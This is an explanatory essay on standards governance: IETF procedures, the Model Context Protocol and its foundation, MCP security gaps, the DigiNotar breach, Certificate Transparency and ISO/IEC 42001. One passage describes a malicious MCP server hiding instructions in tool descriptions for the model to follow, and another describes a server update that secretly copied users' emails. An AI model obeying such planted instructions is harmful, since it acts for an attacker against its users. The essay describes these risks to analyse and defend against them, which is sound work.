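The IETF, whose engineers saw no need for New IP, began in that closed community. Its first meeting, in January 1986, had 21 participants, all from US agencies and their contractors, according to CircleID's *The IETF Evolution* (2021). Within two years it was open to anyone. It has no membership and reserves no seats for governments. It meets in person three times a year and publishes its drafts, minutes, recordings and email discussions, according to Perkins (2024).

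An IETF proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit. A working group may adopt the draft, and its members then revise it on a public mailing list without voting. The group's chairs look for "rough consensus", which means that objections have received a proper answer, though some people may still disagree. At meetings, participants often hum to show support, and the chairs judge from the sound whether to continue. The IETF also expects working implementations, so that engineers find faults before they finalise the text. A steering group gives final approval. Working groups adopt about a fifth of drafts and publish about three-quarters of those, so roughly 15% of all drafts become standards or related documents by this route.

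In 1992, the Internet was running short of addresses, and its senior technical board favoured a replacement based on an OSI protocol. Hundreds of engineers protested at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Russell attributes the protest to prejudice against OSI. Dave Crocker, who was on the steering group, disagreed (Crocker 2013, in *OSI*). He thought the protocol had a reasonable chance of winning and that people were angry because the board had chosen it before the community finished comparing the candidates. The reforms that followed changed how the IETF picks its leaders.

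A nominating committee now appoints the IETF's leaders, mostly for two-year terms. Its ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers who have, for example, attended three of the last five meetings. No more than two may share an employer, so a company can send many engineers to the IETF but cannot buy a leadership position. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition against a leader, the IETF draws a recall committee in the same way, and this committee can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority.

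A company can gain influence in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) by paying engineers to do its work. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) examined more than two million emails sent to IETF mailing lists from 2000 to 2019 and ranked participants by how much they connected others in the discussions. The top 10% sent almost 44% of the emails. From 2010 to 2019, they also wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts, depending on the year. Of the 915 most influential draft authors in 2015–2019, 253 worked for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper.

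Drafts by influential people were also more likely to be adopted. Insiders may favour each other, or experienced engineers may write better drafts, and the data cannot fully separate the two explanations. Influence has become less concentrated over time. In 2000–2004, removing the most influential 5% of participants would have shrunk the main network of correspondents by more than half. By 2015–2019, the same reduction would have required removing about 15%. Other researchers have found that the IETF's confrontational manner keeps non-profit organisations away, which membership rules cannot fix.

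### One tool call

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, now need common formats too. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An application such as Claude Desktop contains an MCP client, a component that manages connections. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether she is free on Friday:

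1. The client connects to her calendar company's server, and the two exchange messages about which features they support.
2. The client asks what tools the server offers. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
3. The application gives this list to the AI model together with the user's question.
4. The model writes a request to use the tool that looks up events, with Friday's date as the input. The client sends it to the server.
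5. The server looks up the date and returns the events.
6. The application passes the result to the model, which answers the user.

Connecting ten assistants to 1,000 services would take 10,000 separate connectors without a common format, but only 1,010 with one, because each assistant and each service needs only its own. Companies solved this coordination problem quickly without any official body. OpenAI adopted MCP, a competitor's protocol, in March 2025, four months after its release. But MCP standardises only the form of a request, so a request to delete a company's records is as valid as one to read a calendar.

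Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports that the protocol had more than 10,000 active public servers by December 2025, and that developers were downloading its official software kits over 97 million times a month. These are the company's own figures, and one developer can account for many downloads. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,000 tools up to February 2026. Bucknall and colleagues put Stein's count of potential servers at more than 70,000, and estimate that the Internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. Setting up a server is much easier than installing a computer was in the 1980s, so the two growth rates measure rather different things.

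### Who controls the protocol

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the AAIF. In August 2026 the AAIF also took in Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents that Google released in April 2025. When it donated MCP, Anthropic said that MCP's governance would not change. The table compares the IETF with the AAIF and with the MCP project inside it, mainly using the account by Bucknall and colleagues.

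| | IETF | AAIF | MCP project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can take part** | Anyone | Member organisations, mostly companies | Anyone can contribute |
| **Membership fees** | None | Higher fees for higher tiers | None |
| **Who fills the top posts** | A committee drawn by lot appoints them | Each of eight "platinum" members appoints one person to the board and one to the technical committee; "gold" members share one board seat | Two lead maintainers, with rules for succession |
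| **Terms** | Mostly two years | The eight companies' seats are permanent | Life |
| **Removal by participants** | Petition by 20, then a three-quarters vote of a recall committee | No procedure | No procedure |

The charter of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) allows no more than eight platinum members, and the same eight have filled every place since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of the 97 new members announced in early 2026 could therefore buy a place in the top tier. Members in the two lowest tiers have no seat on the board. Two people have the final say over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), although more than 12,000 people from over 2,400 organisations had contributed to it by mid-December 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

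For the AAIF's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to its charter, a higher cap on platinum members or the admission of new projects. Some people also hold several posts; for example, one of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the AAIF's technical committee. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to MCP's governance.

The history of OSI supports the argument that a young protocol needs a few people who can make decisions quickly, since TCP/IP's designers were a small group answering to one sponsor and they beat an open committee. But other Linux Foundation projects have found less exclusive arrangements. Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, has a steering committee that its active contributors elect for two-year terms. PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, has a lead maintainer much as MCP does, but a large enough majority of its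 core maintainers can remove that person. Bucknall and colleagues found no cap on top-tier members and no similar start-up veto in the funds behind either project.

Critics of MCP can also copy its code and start a competing version. But they would face the same difficulty as a telegraph company that switches codes alone, because the main AI applications and the largest cloud providers already support the original. Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' products or block features that help competitors, and that outsiders could do little about it. They do not accuse the leaders of abusing their position.

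### Adding security late

Leaders could also put off security measures that their employers dislike. Bucknall and colleagues argue that such delays have worse consequences as a protocol spreads. The Internet's early designers mostly knew and trusted each other and did not include ways to verify who had sent a message. In 1988, a graduate student's self-copying program disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Engineers later produced secure versions of many protocols, but users adopted them slowly. Encryption took two decades to become normal on the Web, and most domain names still lack DNSSEC signatures. A system that lets networks check one another's claims to Internet addresses has only recently reached half of its potential coverage.

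The delays had practical causes, such as equipment that could not work with the new version, and economic ones. An operator pays for a security measure immediately but may get little benefit until others adopt it too. If the operator also keeps the insecure version to communicate with those who have not switched, attackers can still exploit it.

MCP has already gone through a small version of this. Its first specification did not require servers to check who was connecting, because developers mainly used MCP to link programs on one computer. In March 2025, the maintainers added OAuth, an IETF standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. Authorisation stayed optional, but servers that required it over the Web were to use OAuth. The specification also recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself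 automatically with a server it has not used before. This suited a system where any assistant may need to connect to any service.

This method of registration also suited attackers, who can register an application and list their own address for replies. If the server does not check the address properly and a user follows the attacker's link and approves access, the code that opens the user's account can go to the attacker. In November 2025, the maintainers began to prefer a different method but kept the old one for compatibility.

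*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live servers on the Internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and dynamic registration. All of them had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had flaws in the registration.

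That last figure has been repeated more widely than it should be. The 119 servers are only 1.5% of those the team found, and all of them offered the method that turned out to be weak. The team also had to leave out 316 servers because companies had restricted access to them, and those may well have been better protected. The results are good evidence that developers often get dynamic registration wrong, but not that 96.6% of all MCP servers are insecure.

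A dispute in April 2026 was closer to what Bucknall and colleagues fear. OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits pass a command from an application's settings straight to the operating system without checking it, so someone who can alter the settings can run any program on the user's computer. One proposed fix would have let applications start only verified servers, but it would have stopped every existing server of this type from starting until its author published a new file describing it. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on the settings being trustworthy, and that application developers are responsible for protecting them. This position is defensible on technical grounds, since an attacker who can change a program's settings has often broken in already. But the fix had become more disruptive with every server that developers added.

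Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the conditions for a lasting security deficit in MCP, but not that one already exists. Better authentication would leave some of the worst problems unsolved. A malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads in the third step of the calendar example. The message is correctly formatted, and whether the model follows the hidden instructions depends on the model. Developers replace their models every few months, so this weakness could shrink or grow much faster than those in Internet protocols.

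MCP also differs from the early Internet in that a handful of companies make the most popular AI applications, which could make late changes easier. If those applications warned users about unverified servers, or refused to connect to them, server operators would have a strong reason to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building such warnings into the official software kits, providing free tools for scanning servers, and having governments and large customers require verification. They also accept that MCP's concentrated leadership might be able to impose security faster than an open body could, but the response to OX Security suggests that it will not always want to.

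### Naming and identifying agents

Authentication usually establishes which account or application is connecting. A shop that receives an order from an AI agent may also want to know who operates the agent and whether a customer authorised the purchase. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which has supported a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents and a request for comments on their security. NIST's stated aims include trusted adoption of agents and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The aim of US dominance may make other governments hesitate to adopt the standards, even if they also want agents to be trusted.

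The ITU published a standard in March 2025 on requirements and evaluation methods for agents built on large AI models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, is also writing agent standards. None of these bodies controls MCP or Agent2Agent, so their work will matter mainly if the AAIF's projects adopt it or if governments write it into laws and contracts. Government backing may not be enough, since OSI failed despite the American purchasing rule.

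The IETF already has some influence because agent protocols use its standards, such as OAuth. The registration method that MCP now prefers also comes from a draft submitted to the IETF. Under this method, an application identifies itself with a web address, where it publishes its name and the addresses to which servers may send replies. Whoever controls the domain name therefore vouches for the application. This means agents can use the naming system that ICANN coordinates, without a new root.

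In 2025, a group of engineers submitted an Internet-Draft for an Agent Name Service, a separate directory modelled on the domain name system. An agent's name would include its provider, capabilities and version, and a digital certificate would prove that the name was genuine. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so this one doesn't mean that the IETF supports the idea. MCP also has an official public registry of servers, but when the registry opened in September 2025, its organisers left scanning the listed code for later.

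A directory would become a control point only if shops, banks and other services refused unlisted agents. They might do so to reduce fraud, as many mail providers reject messages from unverified senders. Even then, a shop could use a verified name to find out who was responsible for a bad order, but not whether the model behind the agent was safe. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark kept the same name when its developer, after 15 harmless versions, added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address.

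## Web security certificates: what happens when auditors miss a failure

A website's certificate, like a verified name for an agent, shows who is at the other end of a connection but not whether they are honest. It binds a domain name to a public key, which the browser uses to encrypt what it sends, as Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its Chrome browser explains. When a customer opens her bank's website, the bank's server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. A thief on the same network then cannot read her password. But a thief who registers a misspelling of the bank's domain name can get a valid certificate for it.

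Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. An authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a random code on the site. It then signs the certificate with its private key. The browser accepts the signature if the authority is in its root store, a list of trusted authorities that comes with the browser or the operating system.

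Web certificates use a format called X.509, which dates from 1988 and came from the CCITT's work with ISO on a worldwide electronic directory. X.509 remains in use, unlike most of OSI, and Bucknall and colleagues call it foundational to Internet security. The common format lets any browser read any authority's certificates, but browser makers still have to decide which authorities to trust.

In 2011, browsers trusted about 600 certificate authorities and accepted a certificate for any site from any of them, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Even if Google bought its certificates from the most careful authority, an attacker who broke into the most careless one could make a certificate for google.com. If each authority had one chance in 1,000 of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach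 that year would be 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. An authority could save money by neglecting security, while much of the harm fell on websites that had never dealt with it.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries, issued certificates for websites, government services and legally binding electronic signatures. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is a report on the break-in at DigiNotar, written for the security company Fox-IT. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the protected part of the network on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

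DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test was not working. When it was running again on 19 July, there was a mismatch. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find, and the company hired a security firm. By the end of the month, DigiNotar thought the problem was over, but it had missed a certificate valid for every address under google.com. It also had not promptly told its customers or the government.

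In August, an attacker used that certificate to spy on people in Iran. The attacker probably planted forged answers in domain name servers, a kind of forgery that DNSSEC can detect, to send people looking for Gmail to the wrong machine. Their browsers accepted the certificate as valid and showed no warning. Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still good, and the server's records of those checks contain 298,140 different IP addresses. About 95% were in Iran, and the rest were mostly relays that hide a user's location. The number of people affected is less certain, because several people can share an address and older browsers didn't make these checks.

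The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with their logs, which DigiNotar stored on the same machines. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate device that staff activated with smart cards, but it had almost no records of when they used the cards. ICANN films and logs the use of its root key, and similar records at DigiNotar would have shown when staff used their cards. Since nobody could list all the false certificates, browser makers had to reject everything DigiNotar had issued, including genuine certificates.

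The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September and took over its operations. The government needed time to replace its own certificates, and Microsoft agreed to hold back the update that would reject them, according to SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*. Notaries and bailiffs asked a court to let them keep their certificates until they had new ones, but the court refused. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

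### What the auditors had approved

DigiNotar had passed an audit less than eight months before the break-in. PricewaterhouseCoopers' *Certificate* (2010) confirmed that DigiNotar's system for issuing certificates met two European standards. The approval ran for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. After the break-in, Fox-IT's investigators found weak administrator passwords, no antivirus protection, poor logging, and a single username and password that gave access to every certificate server.

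OPTA, the Dutch telecommunications regulator, ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of certificates for electronic signatures. The company's bankruptcy receiver objected that the auditors had never criticised DigiNotar for putting all its certificate servers in one Windows domain or for having no central log. OPTA replied in its *Besluit van het college van de Onafhankelijke Post en Telecommunicatie Autoriteit* (2012) that an auditor's failure to criticise a security measure does not prove that the measure meets the standard. Dutch law presumed that a provider that followed the standard also met most of the legal requirements. But OPTA found that DigiNotar had broken the standard's rules on access rights and separation of roles, so a better standard would not have been enough. OPTA had no authority over website certificates, so oversight of those was left to the auditors and the browser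 makers.

Schultze (2011, *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*) asked on a mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, whether Mozilla would still accept audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers, DigiNotar's auditor. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson replied "TBD". Participants could not tell whether the auditor had done poor work, DigiNotar had hidden something, or a company with such flaws could honestly pass an audit. Schultze suggested that Mozilla should have required more of the audit documents instead of a one-page statement. A former auditor on the list doubted that outsiders could judge the documents.

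Lucas Adamski proposed that if a certificate authority was breached after passing an audit, its auditor should be suspended for six months the first time, a year the second time and life the third. He hoped this would make auditors care about more than repeat business, an incentive economists have since studied in field experiments. His rule would also have punished careful auditors who were unlucky, and might have led auditors to refuse risky clients.

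Browser makers now see more of the findings. After a 2025 audit, for example, the Dutch government's certificate system, PKIoverheid, used Mozilla's public bug tracker to report a minor failing by the telecoms company KPN, which was a missing internal audit at a subcontractor. Publishing findings helps outsiders follow up on them, but it doesn't reveal failures that the auditor missed.

### A public log of every certificate

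Engineers at Google proposed a different repair, called Certificate Transparency, which makes false certificates visible even if no auditor notices the break-in. The IETF published a specification in 2013, and Chrome has required it for all new certificates since 2018. It works as follows:

1. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain and prepares the certificate.
2. It sends a preliminary version to public logs run by at least two different organisations.
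3. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt. The receipt commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time, typically a day.
4. The authority puts the receipts into the final certificate and signs it.
5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the receipts and shows an error if they are missing or false.
6. Site owners, researchers and security companies search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

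With these logs in place, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to either leave the google.com certificate out of them, in which case browsers would have rejected it, or enter it where Google could see it. He also could not have tampered with the record, because other organisations run the logs.

The log operators could be dishonest too, so outsiders need a way to check that they only ever add entries. They rely on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs until one is left. Here *h* is the hash function and the log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D:

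```
                R = h(P, Q)
              /             \
      P = h(a, b)         Q = h(c, d)
       /       \           /       \
  a = h(A)  b = h(B)  c = h(C)  d = h(D)
```

The operator signs and publishes R, the root of the tree. To check that C is in the log, a watcher needs only two other values from the operator, *d* and P. She computes *c* from C, combines it with *d* to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the published R. In a log of a billion certificates, she would need about 30 values.

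She can also check that the operator has removed nothing. Suppose she saved the root, P, when the log held only A and B. Now that the log has four entries, the operator sends her Q, and she checks that P and Q combine to give the published root, R. If the operator had replaced B with another certificate, the left half of the tree would have a different fingerprint, and her saved P would no longer lead to R.

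A dishonest operator could still show one tree to a victim and another to everyone else, so watchers compare the roots they have received. Two different signed roots for a log of the same size prove that the operator cheated.

The logs are useful only if somebody reads them. From February 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's domain name resolver, without Cloudflare's permission. A security researcher, Youfu Zhang, reported three of them on Mozilla's mailing list on 3 September 2025, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS privacy risked by unauthorized certificates*. The evidence had been public for up to a year and a half, but Cloudflare, which specialises in Internet security, had overlooked it. Red Hot Cyber reported that Cloudflare had not been checking the logs regularly. Fina said that the private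 keys had never left its systems and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the minimum rules for website certificates. Auditors check each authority against these rules every year. Each browser maker then decides for itself which authorities to trust.

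A rule change in the Forum needs two-thirds of the authorities' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes, but a browser maker can act alone. In 2019, the authorities voted down a proposal to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates to 398 days. A few months later, Apple announced that its software would reject new certificates with longer lifetimes, and the authorities complied. According to DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, Google will limit each authority to two active website roots in Chrome from September 2027. DigiCert planned to start moving its customers to newer roots in November 2026.

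Certificate authorities follow a browser's rules because they need to be on its list of trusted authorities. If an authority is not on the list, visitors to its customers' sites can get warnings and error pages, according to Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026). Website owners buy certificates mainly to avoid such pages, so they have little reason to buy from an authority that a major browser rejects. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent of this list.

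Removing an authority also hurts its customers, so the threat of removal is weaker against large authorities. In March 2011, a few months before the DigiNotar break-in, an intruder obtained false certificates through Comodo, which had about a quarter of the world market. Browsers kept trusting Comodo. ENISA thought an authority of that size was arguably too large to fail.

Google used a less disruptive penalty for Entrust, a long-established American authority. In June 2024, it announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust's new website certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) set the cut-off at the end of 11 November. Certificates from before then kept working until they expired, so site owners had months to find another supplier. Businesses could also set their own copies of Chrome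 to keep trusting Entrust.

Chrome uses the dates on the log receipts to decide which certificates are new, so Entrust could not escape the cut-off by backdating a certificate, as the Chinese authority WoSign had done to get round an earlier deadline. Certificate Transparency therefore made the penalty easier to impose, as well as making false certificates easier to find.

Google used the same method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome no longer trusts by default any certificates they issued after 31 July 2025. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* reported that Google again cited a pattern of worrying behaviour. Neither case involved a known attack like the one on DigiNotar's users. Not every removal is a punishment. Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* described that month's root changes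 as routine retirements, requests from authorities and a clearer separation of uses.

### Shorter lifetimes

In April 2025, the Forum agreed to cut the maximum certificate lifetime again, this time in stages. The dates below come from Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Certificates needed to cover a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 1 |
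| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 4 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 8 |

One reason is that certificates go out of date. If a company sells its domain, it may still hold a valid certificate for a site that now belongs to someone else. Under the old rules, a certificate could last 398 days, and the authority could issue it using a domain check that was already 398 days old, so a certificate in use could depend on a check made 796 days earlier. By 2029, certificates will last at most 47 days and the checks behind them can be at most 10 days old at issue, which reduces the total to 57 days.

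Authorities can revoke a certificate early, but browsers may still accept it. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), checking the status of every certificate slows down pages, the servers that provide the status are not always reliable, and authorities do not always revoke certificates when they should. An expiry date works without revocation or status checks, because the browser only has to compare it with the current date.

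Hicks confirms in *47-Day TLS Certificates* that the first stage took effect in March 2026. Stanford University's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations* shows the limit affecting an ordinary customer, whose certificates now last one day below the maximum. Renewing a certificate by hand once a year is a nuisance, but doing it eight times a year for hundreds of machines is hardly practical, so many organisations will need software to do it. Those with old equipment that cannot renew automatically will bear most of the burden.

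### How encryption spread

Certificates protect only sites that use HTTPS, the encrypted version of the Web's protocol. The IETF published a description of HTTPS in 2000, but for years it was used mostly for payments, where the card industry required it. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the slow adoption to the price of certificates and the difficulty of installing them, and credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread.

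Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, began offering free certificates to the public in late 2015, along with software to install them. The US government told its agencies to support HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016. Browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled all of them "Not secure".

Before the free certificates and the warnings, a small shop that sold nothing online had to pay for a certificate that few visitors would notice. Free certificates removed most of the expense of complying, and the warnings penalized sites that didn't comply. The mandate covered only federal sites, and many other sites were still unencrypted after its deadline, so it cannot explain most of the change. The free certificates and the warnings overlapped too much in time to show which mattered more.

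Browsers have not pushed DNSSEC in this way. They show no warning when a domain name is unsigned, so its owner loses no visitors, and most .com names are still unsigned.

### The power of the browser makers

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla cast all four browser votes in the 2025 ballot. Any of them can severely damage a certificate authority's business, and nobody elected them. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it sets conditions for its competitors. An applicant for a top-level domain can take ICANN to independent arbitrators, but Entrust had no comparable appeal against Google.

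Defenders of the browser makers' role can reply that someone has to decide which authorities a browser trusts, and that browser makers have good reason to decide carefully because false certificates harm their own users. Browser makers discuss authorities' failures in public, and people who disagree with their decisions can add an authority to their own computers. The authorities also seem to have accepted shorter certificate lifetimes, since 25 voted for them in 2025, five abstained and none voted against.

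That vote is weaker evidence of consent than it looks, because the certificate authorities had little to gain by opposing all four browser makers after Apple overrode their vote on certificate lifetimes. Users don't provide much of a check either, since few people choose a browser for the certificate authorities it trusts. It does help when Google publishes its reasons, because competitors and researchers can see whether it treats similar failures alike.

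An EU regulation adopted in 2024 limits browsers' power to reject certificate authorities. It requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from authorities that member states have approved, but allows precautions when there are well-founded security concerns. Hundreds of researchers had opposed the draft, partly because they feared governments might protect weak authorities from removal. The DigiNotar case partly supports that fear, since the Dutch government relied on the company's certificates and needed Microsoft to delay rejecting them.

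## ISO: management standards and what a certificate proves

DigiNotar's auditors approved its system for issuing digital certificates without objecting to flaws that helped an intruder take it over. Hundreds of thousands of organisations hold certificates under ISO's management standards. The best known are ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO 14001, on the environment. These standards cover how an organisation runs its work. A paint factory certified under ISO 14001 must have an environmental policy, set targets, train its staff and correct its mistakes, but the standard doesn't limit what comes out of the factory's chimney. In December 2023, ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applied the same approach to AI in ISO/IEC 42001.

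### From proposal to published standard

A joint committee of the two organisations, SC 42, writes their AI standards. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee has 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. An American chairs it, and experts from Ireland, Japan and China lead some of its working groups. Companies have no vote, though their employees often write the drafts. A new standard usually goes through these steps:

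1. A national standards body or another authorised group submits a proposal and explains why existing standards fall short.
2. The participating countries vote on it, usually over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and several must promise to supply experts.
3. A working group writes drafts, and the countries send comments until the committee reaches consensus.
4. All national members can vote on the resulting draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
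5. If the text still needs technical changes, members vote again on a final version.
6. ISO publishes the standard, and the committee normally reviews it within five years.

For example, a proposal on generative AI, written on ISO's standard form, argued that no existing standard defined who was responsible for which risks. It warned against holding companies responsible for risks at stages they do not control.

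Most of the new projects that ISO (2026) listed in July 2026 had a timetable of 36 months. Projects also overrun. In October 2024, the AI committee backed a nine-month extension for a classification of AI methods, moving its publication to April 2027 over the United Kingdom's objection (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). A 36-month project begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would have ended in November 2025, a year after Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol.

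The experts' employers, rather than ISO, pay for their time and travel, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity can. ISO and the IEC sell most of their standards, and Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that this limits who benefits from them. Anyone who wants to know exactly what a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has to do must buy the text, whereas the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its standards free of charge.

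### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. The same requirements therefore apply to a frontier developer and to a dental practice that uses AI to read X-rays.

The organisation first decides which of its activities the system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then identify risks, decide how to treat them, and assess how the organisation's AI could affect individuals and society. They keep records of this work, audit it internally and report to senior management, which must ensure that failures are corrected. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and how employees can report concerns. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a "statement of applicability".

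Suppose two developers are worried that criminals will use their chatbots to write malicious software. The first decides to release a model only if it refuses 99% of a set of test requests, and the second requires only 80%. The first developer's model scores 97%, but a manager releases it anyway. The second developer's model scores 82%, and the staff complete every form before releasing it. An auditor would find a failure at the first company and none at the second, although the first company's model refuses more of the requests. The auditor could question the 80% threshold if it contradicted the second company's own policy or risk assessment, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify a threshold to use instead.

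It also sets no limit on a model's capabilities, names no dangerous capability that a developer must test for, and gives nobody outside the company the authority to stop a release. Another problem is that ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a lost contract and a death can appear in the same list of risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these standards with ISO and IEC's guide for writing safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

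The required assessment of effects on individuals and society partly makes up for this. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how to do this assessment. It covers a system's foreseeable uses as well as its intended ones, and recommends documenting possible effects throughout the system's life. But it is guidance, so a company cannot fail an audit for ignoring it.

### Three years of audits

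A certifier's auditors first check whether the company has a policy, a risk assessment and the other required records. They then visit the company to see whether staff follow these documents. They might pick one product release, ask who approved it, and trace the decision back to the risk assessment. If they find a serious failure, the company must correct it before getting a certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. Auditors check part of the management system at least once a year and reassess all of it before the certificate expires. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so auditors may see the records of only some of the models released in that period. They do not have to test any of the models.

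ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds a requirement for AI-specific knowledge to ISO's general rules for certifiers. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 also envisages using the standard in wider schemes for certifying AI products and services, and has set up a joint group on such schemes with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. A product scheme could test the model, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a pass.

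### What developers have had certified

Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it was one of the first frontier developers to obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman, an American firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. ISO and the IEC did not publish their requirements for AI certifiers until six months later.

In its announcement, Anthropic described the scope only as "our AI management system", without saying which teams, models or stages of development the auditors examined. When Amazon's cloud business, which has also trained large models, announced a certificate in November 2024, it named the four services covered. One was Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Customers can learn more about what the auditors covered from Amazon's narrower description, but a certificate for a cloud service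 need not cover how a developer trained the models behind it.

Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation that it had a framework for identifying and reducing risks, which fairly describes what such an audit checks. It said the framework included "rigorous testing" to verify that systems behave as intended. A reader could take this to mean that Schellman had verified how Claude behaves, but the standard does not require this check. Anthropic sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate and voluntary commitment.

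Customers have some interest in these certificates but may not insist on them. They can look up Anthropic's in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards and found that companies had adopted few of these standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 an exception. They note that in some industries a few dominant buyers, such as supermarkets, can force suppliers to get certified. Businesses in every sector buy access to AI models, so no single group of buyers has that much power over the developers.

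### Whether certified companies behave differently

Researchers have had much longer to study ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers allowed for each facility's earlier emissions and record of compliance. This is encouraging because ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, leaves companies to set their own targets. But inspectors could penalise the facilities under the Clean Air Act whether or not they were certified, so the results do not show what the standard would achieve without such a law.

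David Levine and Michael Toffel compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. Adopters were more likely to stay in business, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of injuries did not fall. Customers often require ISO 9001, so some of the growth may have come from orders that only a certified company could win. ISO 9001 is about product quality, and the small change in injuries suggests that a management standard may do little for outcomes it does not target.

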